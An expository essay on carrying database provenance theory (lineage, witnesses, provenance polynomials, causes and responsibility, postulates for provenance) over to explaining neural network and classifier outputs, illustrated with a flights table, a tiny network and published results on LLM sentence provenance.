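# Database provenance theory as a standard for explaining neural network outputs

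## What database provenance is, and how it maps onto a neural network

In computing, the provenance of a piece of data is a record of which other data produced it and how. The term comes from the art world, where it means the history of a work's ownership. Database researchers adopted it in the late 1990s, according to the book-length survey *Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021). When a company's database returned a name or figure that looked wrong, someone had to find the stored entries behind it. To address this problem, researchers developed a body of theory with exact definitions of what it means to explain a result and proofs of how those definitions relate.

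The same question is harder to answer for neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition. A network turns an input into an output through millions or billions of multiplications and additions. Researchers have proposed many ways to explain a particular output, but they have no agreed test of a good explanation. *Query languages for neural networks* (2024), a paper from database research, argues that the many existing notions of explanation need formal, logical definitions. Database theory already has such definitions for queries. Whether they also work for neural networks is an open question, and few authors have compared the two fields.

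### Five flights and a query

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table is a tuple, and the tuple is the unit that provenance usually traces. Here is a table of flights with five tuples:

| Label | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | Paris | Rome |
| f2 | Rome | Athens |
| f3 | Paris | Vienna |
| f4 | Vienna | Athens |
| f5 | Paris | Athens |

A query is a function that takes tables and returns a table. Consider this one: can a traveller get from Paris to Athens with exactly one change? In Datalog, a query language built on logic, it reads

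Answer(x, y) :– Flights(x, z), Flights(z, y), with x = Paris and y = Athens.

The pair (x, y) belongs in the answer if the table holds a flight from x to some city z and another from z to y. A database system can compute the answer in three steps. First, it joins the table with itself, pairing each flight with every flight that leaves from its destination. The only two pairs are f1 with f2 (Paris–Rome–Athens) and f3 with f4 (Paris–Vienna–Athens). Then it keeps the pairs that start in Paris and end in Athens, as both do. Finally, it drops the middle city, a step known as projection. The two rows are now identical, so they merge into a single result, (Paris, Athens).

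The direct flight f5 never pairs with anything, because no flight in the table leaves from Athens.

### Lineage, witnesses, locations and polynomials

Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, gave an early formal account of which rows a result comes from. They studied data warehouses, which combine data from many sources. In their example, an analyst has a list of "promising" industries and wants to know why computers are on it. The entry traces back to four source rows, all about one of the two computer companies in the tables.

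Their definition starts with a single operation, such as a join. The lineage of a result row is the largest selection of input rows that meets two conditions: the operation applied to the selection gives exactly that result row, and every selected row contributes something to it. For a query of several steps, one applies the definition backwards, step by step. The result (Paris, Athens) came from two intermediate rows. The first of these came from f1 and f2, the second from f3 and f4. The lineage is therefore {f1, f2, f3, f4}. (Cui and Widom treat a table that a query uses twice as two copies, so strictly their answer is {f1, f3} for the first leg and {f2, f4} for the second.)

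Lineage correctly leaves out f5. But someone who saw only the set {f1, f2, f3, f4} could easily conclude that the journey takes four flights, because the set doesn't show that there are two routes and that either is enough.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced a finer distinction between why-provenance, the source data that helped produce a result, and where-provenance, the places from which the database took the result's values. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) restates both for ordinary tables. Why-provenance is based on witnesses. A witness is any subset of the input rows from which the query still returns the result. The flights table has 32 subsets, and 14 of them are witnesses for (Paris, Athens), namely those that contain {f1, f2}, {f3, f4} or both. Why-provenance keeps only one witness for each way of satisfying the query, in this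 case {f1, f2} and {f3, f4}.

Both of these are also minimal witnesses, since neither contains a smaller witness. In general, the short list can include witnesses that are not minimal. Rewriting the query in an equivalent form can change the short list but not the minimal witnesses.

Where-provenance identifies the individual cells from which a value was copied. In the result, "Paris" is a copy of the "From" cell of f1 and of f3, and "Athens" is a copy of the "To" cell of f2 and of f4. The row f5 contains both city names in the right columns but contributes nothing to the result. A search that ranked rows by how closely their wording matched the question would very likely put f5 first. Exact definitions are useful largely because a row can look relevant without having produced the result.

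How-provenance records the derivation itself. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give every tuple its own variable and let the query calculate with the variables. Where a join combines two rows, their variables multiply. Where a projection or a union merges several rows into one, their expressions add. For the flights, the join yields f1·f2 and f3·f4, and the projection adds them:

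f1·f2 + f3·f4

This is the provenance polynomial of (Paris, Athens). The products give the tuples that work together and the sum gives the alternatives. It can also be put to work. Write 1 for a flight that runs and 0 for one that does not, and the polynomial gives the number of routes left: 2 on a normal day, 1 if the airline cancels f1, 0 if it cancels f1 and f4. (Numbers are only one choice; Green and colleagues show that the same polynomial can take values in a whole family of algebraic structures known as semirings.)

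For the flights, a list of minimal witnesses would have given the same information. The polynomial is more informative when a query uses a tuple more than once. Green and colleagues work through a query whose result has two rows with the same lineage, the tuples r and s. One row has the polynomial 2r² + rs and the other 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be unreliable, setting it to 0 removes the first row, but the second survives because two of its derivations use only s. Lineage (Cui and Widom's term, which Green and colleagues replace with "why-provenance") cannot show this difference.

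### Why a witness has to be minimal

The flight query is monotone, which means that adding rows to the table never removes a result. In symbols, if D₁ ⊆ D₂, then Q(D₁) ⊆ Q(D₂). For example, a new flight can add a route from Paris to Athens without removing any existing route. Much of this theory relies on this property.

Every superset of a witness is therefore also a witness. If {f1, f2} yields the result, so does {f1, f2, f5}, and so does the whole table. Glavic proves this and concludes that if an explanation only has to be sufficient to produce the result, the entire database always qualifies, however much irrelevant data it contains. To exclude irrelevant rows, an explanation must also be subset-minimal, meaning that it produces the result and no proper subset of it does. Both {f1, f2} and {f3, f4} meet this requirement. Keeping only the rows that the result cannot do without would leave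 nothing from the flights table, because no single cancellation closes both routes.

Monotone queries have two further conveniences, which are easy to overlook because databases so often provide them.

Calling a set of rows "sufficient" can mean that it produces the result when all other rows are removed, or that it guarantees the result whatever other rows are present. The two meanings are equivalent for a monotone query, but they differ if the query becomes "one change, and no direct flight". The rows f1 and f2 alone still yield (Paris, Athens), but adding f5 removes it, so {f1, f2} is sufficient only in the first sense. For a neural network, "sufficient" is best reserved for the second, stronger meaning, with a stated range of alternatives for everything else.

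Monotonicity also makes it easy to check whether a witness is minimal. It is enough to remove each row on its own and test whether the remaining rows still produce the result. If a smaller subset of the witness produces the result, then so does the witness with any one row outside that subset removed. Without monotonicity, removing any single row can lose the result even though a smaller subset still produces it.

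### A neural network in outline

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. A tiny one can imitate the flight query. Give it five inputs, x1 to x5, each of which is 1 if the flight runs and 0 if it does not. Two units in the middle, called neurons, compute

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = max(0, x3 + x4 − 1),

and the output is y = h1 + h2. A value of y above 0.5 counts as "yes". The neuron h1 reaches 1 only when both Rome flights run, and h2 does the same for Vienna. The input x5 has a weight of zero.

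A forward pass computes the output from the input, and the intermediate values are called activations. With all five flights running, h1 and h2 both have activation 1, and y is 2.

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, works on the same principle at a much larger scale. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between token positions, and blocks of neurons transform the numbers at each position. The last step gives every possible next token a probability. Heads, neurons and whole layers are components of the network. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network's outputs on a large set of examples come closer to the desired ones.

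A feature is a property that a network represents, such as a sentence being in French. It is often a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, rather than a single neuron. Features may share neurons and interfere with each other, which is called superposition. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. In the tiny network, the inputs x1 and x2, the neuron h1 and the output form a circuit for the route through Rome.

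Researchers test such claims by interfering with the forward pass. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Ablating h1 lowers y from 2 to 1, but the answer remains "yes" because a second route exists, just as cancelling f1 in the flights table leaves the result in place. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that h1 does nothing.

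Patching replaces an activation with the value that the same component had on a different input. On a day when f1 and f3 do not run, both neurons have activation 0 and the answer is "no". Copying in h1 = 1 from the normal day, with everything else unchanged, raises the output to 1 and changes the answer to "yes". This shows that h1 is enough to restore the "yes" answer, whereas ablation tested whether h1 was necessary for it.

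### What takes the place of the rows

To carry the definitions over, one has to say what corresponds to the query and what to the tuples. There are three natural choices.

| Object of study | Query | Tuples | Removing a tuple |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | The forward pass | Tokens, sentences or pixels | Deleting or masking part of the input |
| The inside of the network | The forward pass | Heads, neurons or features | Ablation or patching |
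| The training data | The training run, followed by a forward pass | Training examples | Training again without the example |

Only the choice in the first row has a source that adopts the database definitions and tests them on real models. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) treats a large language model as the query and the sentences of a document as the tuples. The motivating case is a project where journalists extract officers' names from more than 3,500 police use-of-force files, about 1.5 million pages in all. Someone has to check each name the model returns against a 35-page document. The paper defines a "verifiable provenance" as a selection of sentences, in their original order, from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question, which is effectively a witness under another name.

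More casual explanations often fail this test. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash to identify the sentences behind their own answers, then asked the question again with only those sentences as context. The models gave the same answer in 74%, 65% and 53% of cases, respectively. Selecting the tenth of the text most similar to the question did no better, reproducing the answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. These models are now old, and newer ones may well identify the sentences more accurately, but the problem is the same as with f5 in the flights table, and their selections still need to be checked.

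The word "provenance" is already used for training examples, but it refers to a different mechanism than in databases. *Provenance Networks* (2025) proposes networks that map each input to an index in the training set as well as to the usual internal representation, so that every prediction comes with a pointer to the training data that support it. The network learns to produce this pointer as an output, whereas a witness is a claim about what would happen if the other training examples were removed, and checking that claim requires retraining.

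The middle row of the table, with components as tuples, comes from comparing the definitions. The nearest published work reverses the roles and treats the network as the data. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, represents a neural network as a weighted graph and studies logical languages for querying it, including first-order logic with an added operation for sums. "Querying" a network ordinarily means feeding it an input and reading the output. *Query languages for neural networks* contrasts this with querying a table of employees and salaries, where one can look up Anne's salary but also ask how many people earn less than Anne, or whether any two earn the same. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) adds a distinction between queries that depend on a network's internal structure and "model-agnostic" ones, which give the same answer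 for any two networks that compute the same function.

This line of work makes a witness made of neurons a reasonable idea, although it does not define one. Once a network is stored as a table of weighted connections, running it on an input is a computation over that table, so one can ask which rows are needed to produce the output.

### What a database supplies for free

The flights example runs smoothly because a database provides three things that the definitions take for granted.

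The first is a set of discrete units that can be present or absent. A table without f1 is still a valid table. With a document, somebody has to choose between words, sentences and paragraphs as the units, and the choice determines what counts as minimal. The problem is harder inside a network, because the calculation needs a number from every neuron. Setting a neuron to zero does not make it absent, because zero is also a value. In the tiny network, h1 = 0 means that there is no route through Rome.

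Discrete units also make contribution a matter of yes or no. Glavic has a small example of what happens otherwise, a formula that decides on loans:

score = −0.2 × loan amount + 0.6 × assets − 0.3 × criminal record

The bank grants the loan if the score is positive. All quantities lie between 0 and 1. An applicant named Peter has a loan amount of 0.1, assets of 0.002 and a criminal record of 1, so his score is −0.02 + 0.0012 − 0.3, or about −0.32. Bob's values for the same fields are 0.35, 0.8 and 0, so his score is −0.07 + 0.48, or 0.41. Tracing the fields shows only that both decisions depend on the same three, and therefore that the bank ignores income. It does not show that Peter's criminal record accounts for nearly all of his score. As Glavic points out, data dependencies record that an influence exists but do not measure it. Tracing is even less informative for real networks, because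 training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. If training had left a weight of 0.01 on x5 in the flight network, f5 would belong to the lineage of every answer even though it could never change one.

The second thing is a readable query. In the flight query, the projection shows where alternatives arise, and the join shows where tuples depend on each other. Glavic (2024), in a set of course slides titled *Provenance Models*, separates methods that use this knowledge from black-box methods, which can only run the computation on different inputs and look at the output. Sufficiency and minimality apply to any computation that maps a set to a set, including a black box. But testing a black box can, in the worst case, require a run on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n input units. That is 32 runs for five flights and about a trillion for a text of 40 sentences.

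Lin and colleagues, who can query their models but not see inside them, describe their method as reverse-engineering the answer after the fact. They first discard blocks of text that look irrelevant, then try to delete the remaining sentences one by one or in growing batches until no further deletion succeeds. Without the first step, deleting sentences one by one from the full text took more than two hours on documents averaging 9,000 tokens and cost over a hundred times as much as answering the question. Access to the weights makes every operation of the network visible, but the operations are sums and products of numbers, with no joins or projections to separate one derivation from another.

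The third is an exact test of whether the result is still there. In a database, the row (Paris, Athens) is either in the output or not. A language model may write "2012" one time and "year 2012" the next, so Lin and colleagues let a second model judge whether two answers are equivalent. On 2,000 pairs of sentences with known labels, such judges were right about 94% of the time. That is good enough for many purposes, but the test for being a witness can still give a wrong answer. For numerical outputs, someone must set a tolerance before the test can be applied. Ablating h1 halved the output of the flight network, so whether the result survived depends entirely on the threshold of 0.5.

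When a result comes from arithmetic, a minimal witness can be uninformative even if the test is exact. Lin and colleagues give the example of the numbers 1 to 5, whose average is 3. One minimal witness for that average is the number 3 alone, which explains nothing. They present this as an extreme case and restrict their method to questions that resemble monotone queries. However, a neuron computes a weighted sum, which is similar to an average.

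Monotonicity has to be checked separately, because a neural network need not be monotone. Lin and colleagues took minimal witnesses, drew 100 random supersets of each from the same document, and counted how many kept the answer. On average across three datasets, 94% of supersets kept it for GPT-4o, 91% for GPT-4o mini and 88% for Gemini 2 Flash. They report these figures as the share of tasks that are "strongly monotonic". That description is too generous, because by their own definition a task fails if even one superset loses the answer, so the average could be 90% even if very few tasks passed.

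They also define a weaker property, under which sentences can be added to any witness one at a time, in some order, up to the full text without ever losing the answer. Between 97% and 99% of tasks had this property when they searched upwards from one minimal witness. Lin and colleagues state a theorem that under this property the one-at-a-time deletion test is enough to establish subset-minimality, but the proof has a gap. Suppose a text has four sentences, a to d, and the answer survives only on {a}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c} and the full text. Each of these sets has an unbroken path up to the full text. The set {a, b, c} passes the deletion test because no two of its sentences give the answer, but it is not subset-minimal because {a} alone gives the answer. The paths that the definition guarantees need not pass through the set being tested. For any model, their method therefore guarantees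 only a set from which no single sentence can be removed, which is weaker than a minimal witness in the database sense.

A database provenance criterion can therefore keep its wording when applied to a neural network but lose some of its force. For the witness, minimality and the full list of derivations, we need to ask whether each still identifies something definite when researchers choose the units, the computation has no visible divisions between steps, and two outputs count as the same if they differ by less than a set tolerance.

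## Which demands on an explanation can hold together

Reasonable demands on an explanation can conflict even in a database, where the units, the steps and the test of the result are all exact. *Postulates for Provenance* (Bogaerts, Jakubowski and Van den Bussche, 2024) lists seven such demands and proves which of them can hold together. It defines an explanation as a selection of facts from the database. It allows any query in first-order logic, which builds statements with "and", "or", "not", "for some" and "for all". Several of the conflicts depend on "not", which most earlier work on provenance left out.

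### Why absent facts belong in an explanation

*Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2026) illustrates the problem with two French fish stews. In its example database, matelote meunière contains fish, and matelote pochouse contains both fish and meat. The query is whether some recipe contains fish but not meat, and the answer is yes because of the meunière. If an explanation is any minimal set of rows from which the query still returns "yes", then the single row "pochouse contains fish" also qualifies, because on its own it describes a recipe without meat. But the full database also lists meat in the pochouse, so this row has nothing to do with the answer.

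The explanation must include both that the meunière contains fish and that the database lists no meat for it. Bogaerts and colleagues therefore treat every possible row as a fact, positive if the row is in the database and negative if it is not. An explanation includes some of these facts and leaves the rest unknown. A completion makes each unknown fact true or false, in any combination. The explanation is sufficient if the query returns the result under every completion.

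When the query "one change, and no direct flight" runs on a table without the direct flight f5, the set {f1, f2} is sufficient only with the added negative fact "no flight from Paris to Athens".

Under this definition, adding actual facts to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, even if the query contains "not", because learning another true fact can only rule out completions. As with queries without negation, we can therefore show that a sufficient set is subset-minimal by dropping each fact on its own and checking that the remaining facts are no longer sufficient.

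One drawback is the number of absences to list. Four cities give 16 possible rows, counting flights from a city to itself, and 11 of them are absent from the flights table. Bienvenu and colleagues consider an alternative that lists only rows that are present but checks every "not" against the whole database. The explanation for the stews is then just "meunière contains fish".

They have a more serious objection to requiring the result under every completion. Suppose Ann and Bea are married, Carl is unmarried, Ann is looking at Bea, and Bea is looking at Carl. The query is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one, and it is satisfied because Bea is looking at Carl. But another sufficient set leaves out whether Bea is married: Ann is married, Ann is looking at Bea, Bea is looking at Carl, and Carl is unmarried. If Bea is married, she is looking at unmarried Carl, and if she is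 not, married Ann is looking at her. This set is subset-minimal, yet it includes Ann's marriage, which plays no part in how the query is actually satisfied. Such explanations grow without limit as the chain of people gets longer, while the actual derivation always needs three facts.

Bienvenu and colleagues reject the definition for this reason. Their own version requires the chosen facts to match the query's conditions one by one. This works well when the conditions can be read from the query, but a neural network has no list of conditions to match. Truth under every completion is easier to apply to a network because it depends only on inputs and outputs. However, the example shows that a set can guarantee an output without describing how the output came about.

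### Causes and responsibility

A sufficient set guarantees a result. Bogaerts and colleagues define a cause as a minimal set of actual facts whose reversal removes the guarantee of the result. Reversing a fact means deleting a row that is present or inserting one that is absent.

In the original flights example, with all five flights and no condition about direct ones, cancelling a single flight never removes (Paris, Athens). It takes one cancellation on each route, so there are four causes:

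{f1, f3}, {f1, f4}, {f2, f3} and {f2, f4}.

If the flight from Vienna to Athens did not exist, there would be only one route, and the causes would be {f1} and {f2}.

When a query uses negation, reversing one fact can change the result and reversing another can restore it. Suppose three statements are all true and the query is whether an odd number of them are true. Reversing any one statement makes the answer "no", so each statement is a cause on its own. Reversing any two leaves the answer at "yes", so no pair is a cause.

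This definition adapts one from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In one of Halpern's examples, a forest fire follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause, because removing either would have prevented the fire. If either would have been enough, only the pair is a cause, and the lightning and the match are each part of it. Earlier versions of the definition did not distinguish these cases, because they named the lightning and the match as separate causes in both. Halpern grants that calling each a cause when either would have been enough may be closer to ordinary usage, and knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right.

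Database research first adopted the older, single-item kind of cause. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, start from the counterfactual cause, a tuple whose deletion removes the answer. A tuple is an actual cause if it becomes a counterfactual cause after some set of other tuples, called a contingency, is deleted. Deleting the contingency alone must not remove the answer. For f1, the set {f3} is a contingency because cancelling f3 still leaves the traveller a route through Rome, and cancelling f1 as well removes that last route.

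The responsibility of a tuple measures how close it is to being decisive:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency).

Each of the flights f1 to f4 needs one other cancellation to become decisive, so each has responsibility 1/2. No contingency makes f5 decisive, so its responsibility is 0.

The responsibility score is meant for ranking long lists. In an example from Meliou and colleagues, someone looks up the genres of films by Tim Burton, a director known for dark fantasy, and is surprised to find "Musical". The film *Sweeney Todd* ties for first place with three directors, Tim, David and Humphrey Burton, each scoring 1/3. The three directors show that the query matched only the surname. *Manon Lescaut*, a film by Humphrey Burton, comes last with 1/5, because it becomes decisive only after four other deletions.

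For queries without negation, Bogaerts and colleagues prove that a tuple is an actual cause in the sense of Meliou and colleagues exactly when it belongs to one of their own set-valued causes. A tuple's responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that contains it. This score doesn't show which tuples belong to the same cause. For example, four flights with responsibility 1/2 each could be two routes of two flights, or a single route with two interchangeable flights for each of its two legs.

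Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, point out another weakness. Suppose the traveller accepts at most one change, and the table contains only f1, f2 and the direct flight f5. The direct flight is enough by itself, while f1 and f2 work only together, yet all three have responsibility 1/2. Bienvenu and colleagues propose scoring each tuple by adding up 1/size over the minimal witnesses that contain it, which gives 1 to f5 and 1/2 to each of the others.

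They also argue that axioms have not settled the choice of score. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of four axioms. But one of these axioms concerns the sum of two games, and the sum of two yes-or-no queries is not a yes-or-no query. Another requires the scores to add up to 1 whenever the answer is yes, so adding a relevant row changes the scores of unrelated rows.

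### A sufficient set meets every cause

Sufficient sets and causes determine each other. Bogaerts and colleagues give a short proof that a set of actual facts is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one fact with every cause. They call this the hitting-set lemma.

Suppose a set B contains none of the facts in some cause C. Reversing the facts in C removes the result but leaves everything in B true. B therefore has a completion without the result, so B is not sufficient.

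If B is not sufficient, some completion of B lacks the result. Reversing the facts on which that completion differs from the actual database removes the result, so those facts include a cause. The completion agrees with the database on everything in B, so none of those facts is in B, and B misses that cause.

In the flights example, {f1, f2} and {f3, f4} each contain at least one flight from each of the four causes. The set {f1, f3} is itself a cause, but it contains no flight from {f2, f4}, and it is not sufficient because two first legs do not make a route to Athens. Conversely, the causes are the minimal sets that contain at least one element of every sufficient set. The argument does not depend on databases, and the same duality holds for circuits in image classifiers.

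The lemma implies that an experiment that removes one part at a time finds only the causes with a single member. In the flights example it finds none, so someone who stopped there would conclude that no flight mattered. Researchers who ablate single components of a network run the same risk when the network has backup components.

### Seven postulates, and minimality

Six of the seven demands form three pairs, each with one demand about proofs and one about causes. A proof here is one term of the provenance polynomial, such as f1·f2. Proofs depend on how the query is written, while causes are the same for all equivalent queries. In *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, Grädel and Tannen (2018) extended the polynomials to queries with negation by giving negative facts their own variables. They first rewrite the query so that "not" applies only to single facts, then multiply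 for "and" and add for "or", as before. If n5 stands for the absence of the direct flight, the query "one change, and no direct flight" has the polynomial f1·f2·n5 + f3·f4·n5.

| Demand | For proofs | For causes |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The explanation has the same proofs as the full database | The explanation has the same causes as the full database |
| Containment | It includes all the facts of at least one proof | It includes all the facts of at least one cause, if there is one |
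| Relevance | It includes only facts that occur in some proof | It includes only facts that occur in some cause |

An explanation preserves proofs exactly when it includes every fact that occurs in any proof, and likewise preserves causes when it includes every fact that occurs in any cause. Proof preservation is a precise form of derivation completeness, since the explanation keeps every way the actual data led to the result.

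The seventh postulate, determinism, requires each result to have exactly one explanation. Bogaerts and colleagues also require, as ground rules, that every explanation be sufficient, that every result have at least one explanation, and that the method not depend on the names of the tables or the order of the two sides of an "or" or an "and".

The entire database satisfies five of the seven postulates. It fails only the two relevance postulates, which are there to keep out unrelated facts.

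Minimality is a further demand, compatible with any of the six in the table. An explanation is minimal for a chosen set of demands if no proper subset of it is sufficient and meets them all. In the flights example, if sufficiency is the only requirement, the minimal explanations are {f1, f2} and {f3, f4}. If the explanation must also contain a cause, they are the four three-flight subsets of {f1, f2, f3, f4}. If it must preserve all proofs, the only one is {f1, f2, f3, f4}. Which explanations are minimal therefore depends on the other demands, so a claim of minimality needs to state them.

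### Three small formulas

No method can satisfy both proof containment and cause relevance for all queries. Let P be a true statement, and let the query be "P or not-P". This query is true whatever the data, so no reversal can make it false and it has no causes. Only the empty explanation therefore satisfies cause relevance. It is sufficient, but it contains no proof, because the only proof uses the fact P.

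The formula "P or (not-P and Q)" is closer to what arises in practice. Suppose a passenger takes the plane if it runs (P), and otherwise takes the train if that runs (Q). Today both run, and the passenger arrives. The only proof is P, since not-P is false. But cancelling just one of the two would not prevent the arrival, so the only cause is {P, Q}. Proof relevance therefore excludes the train, which the passenger never boarded, but cause containment requires it, so no explanation can satisfy both.

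Both postulates are reasonable here, but they apply to different questions. An explanation of how the passenger arrived should leave out the train, while an explanation of what would have prevented the arrival has to mention it.

Halpern's full definition can avoid this conflict because it allows intermediate steps to be included as variables and any variable to be held at its actual value. If we add a variable for "boards the train", which is actually false, and hold it at false, cancelling the plane prevents the arrival. The plane alone is then a cause, and the train is not part of one. Halpern uses the same approach when two children throw stones at a bottle, and concludes that only the child whose stone hit first caused it to break. However, causes then depend on which intermediate steps the model includes, so they are no longer the same for all equivalent queries.

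The last formula, "P or Q" with both true, needs no negation. It has two minimal sufficient sets, {P} and {Q}. If a method returns only {P}, it must return {Q} when the names P and Q are swapped throughout, because its output must not depend on names. But the swapped query, "Q or P", is the original with its two sides reordered, so the method must also return {Q} for the original. It would then give two different explanations for the same result, so it would not be deterministic. A method that returns a single minimal explanation must therefore break ties arbitrarily, for example by alphabetical order. Requiring the smallest explanation instead of a subset-minimal one does not help, because {P} and {Q} are the same size, as are the routes through Rome and Vienna.

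Minimality and completeness conflict for the same formula, because a minimal set containing one proof has either P or Q, while preserving both proofs requires both facts.

An explanation can be both minimal and deterministic if it must also preserve all proofs, all causes, or both. Exactly one minimal set meets each of these requirements, and Bogaerts and colleagues prove that these are the only cases in which a minimal explanation can be unique for every query. Such an explanation has to list all the alternatives.

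### Queries without negation

Without "not", some of the conflicts disappear, namely those from "P or not-P" and "P or (not-P and Q)". This is because causes then contain only rows that are present, every fact in a cause also occurs in some proof, and every sufficient set contains a proof.

The one remaining conflict among the six paired postulates is between proof preservation and cause relevance. Suppose a request goes through if the manager signs, or if the manager and the deputy both sign, and both have signed. If P is the manager's signature and Q is the deputy's, the formula is "P or (P and Q)" and its proofs are P and P·Q. Withdrawing the manager's signature would stop the request, but withdrawing the deputy's would make no difference, so the only cause is {P}. An explanation that preserves both proofs must therefore include the deputy's signature, which cause relevance excludes.

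The argument from "P or Q" also holds. Even for monotone queries, the best-behaved case in database theory, an output can have more than one minimal explanation.

### What carries over to other explanation methods

Bogaerts and colleagues prove their theorems for database queries and do not discuss neural networks, but the argument from "P or Q" applies directly to a network that computes this function. One such network adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, with equal weights and outputs "yes" when the total is above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, either one alone guarantees that output. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so a method that treats identical roles identically cannot pick only one of them.

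In a trained network, two weights are rarely exactly equal, so a method can break the tie by choosing the input with the larger weight. This is less arbitrary than alphabetical order, but it adds a preference unrelated to sufficiency or minimality. If the weights are 1.00 and 1.01, a little more training could reverse the choice without changing any answer.

The results about proofs are harder to apply to neural networks, because a network does not come with a list of derivations. One has to decide what counts as a proof in a network before asking whether an explanation preserves every proof.

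For classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, there are similar theorems that do not rely on proofs. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, state ten axioms for methods that explain a decision by some of the input's features, and identify five combinations that no method can satisfy. One of these is listing every valid explanation while keeping each free of unnecessary features. The reason is simple: adding a feature to a valid explanation leaves it valid, so a full list includes padded ones. (Listing every subset-minimal explanation avoids this conflict, but it is a different demand.)

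Another conflict arises when a method checks its explanations against a sample of inputs instead of all possible inputs. Amgoud and colleagues give an example with two features, where the class is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sample contains only the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1). "The second feature is 0" then appears to guarantee class 0, but the input (1, 0) has class 1. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method using such checks can meet four demands together: always give an explanation, take it from the input itself, leave out every unnecessary feature, and ensure that explanations for different classes never fit the same input.

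"Complete", "minimal" and "unique" are therefore separate claims about an explanation, and each needs its own evidence. If an output has two independent derivations, no method can give an explanation that is all three, however simple the system. Logic does not determine which demand to give up. Bogaerts and colleagues suggest asking domain experts which kinds of explanation they find most useful for real queries.

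## Minimal sets of inputs that fix a classifier's answer

Research on classifiers has used sufficiency and subset-minimality for years under other names. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a program to accept or reject submitted papers. The editor could tell a rejected author that the program rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever its other features.

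Barceló and colleagues define a sufficient reason for classifiers whose input features are all 0 or 1. It is a set of the input's feature values that fixes the class, whatever values the other features take.

Other papers use the term "abductive explanation", from abduction, which means reasoning back from a result to what would account for it. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls any sufficient set a "weak abductive explanation" and a subset-minimal one an "abductive explanation".

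This definition is equivalent to the sufficient explanation of Bogaerts and colleagues, with feature values 1 and 0 corresponding to present and absent rows. Both definitions require the same result under every completion, so the hitting-set lemma holds for classifiers too. But an unknown row is either present or absent, whereas a pixel's brightness can take many values, and someone has to decide which values to consider.

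### One unit and three ranges

A single unit shows how much depends on that decision. It has three inputs and answers "yes" if

3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 ≥ 5.

The actual input is (1, 1, 1), so the sum is 7 and the margin is 2. Suppose we hold some inputs at 1 and let the others vary freely between 0 and 1. At worst, a free input drops to 0 and lowers the sum by its weight. The fixed inputs are sufficient if the free ones together can lower the sum by at most 2. We can therefore free x2 or x3, but not both, and we can never free x1. The minimal sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}.

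If free inputs stay between 0.5 and 1, every loss is half as large. Freeing x2 and x3 together can lower the sum by at most 2, and freeing x1 can lower it by at most 1.5, so the minimal sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}. If free inputs stay between 0.8 and 1, all three together can lower the sum by at most 1.4, so no input has to be fixed and the empty set is sufficient.

| Range of free inputs | Largest loss from x1, x2, x3 | Minimal sufficient sets | Causes |
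|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3, 2, 2 | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} | {x1} and {x2, x3} |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5, 1, 1 | {x1} and {x2, x3} | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | The empty set | None |

The last column lists the minimal sets of inputs that can change the answer by moving within the range. The sufficient sets in the first row are the causes in the second, and vice versa, although the weights and the actual input are the same. In the first row x1 belongs to every sufficient set, while in the second the answer can be fixed without it. An empty explanation means that no change within the range can alter the answer, though inputs may still have contributed to it.

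The range over which free features can vary also affects the size of explanations in trained networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) explained a network's predictions of heart disease from 13 features. When free features could move by up to 0.1 in standardised units, an explanation contained 29% of the features on average. When the continuous features could take any value between the lowest and highest in the training data, the average rose to 61%.

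### Testing a set and searching for a minimal one

For a network with many layers, researchers can't read the losses directly from the weights, so they use a neural network verifier, a program that checks whether the output has a given property for every input in a region. To test a set of features, they define the region in which those features keep their actual values and the others range over the allowed alternatives. The set is sufficient if every input in the region gets the same class as the original input.

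Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, work through a small case. On the input (0, 1, 1), a network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it chooses class 2. Now hold the second and third features at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One neuron adds twice the first feature, twice the second and once the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges forward through the network puts the score for class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so fixing those two features is sufficient. (It is not minimal, because the third feature is sufficient on its own.)

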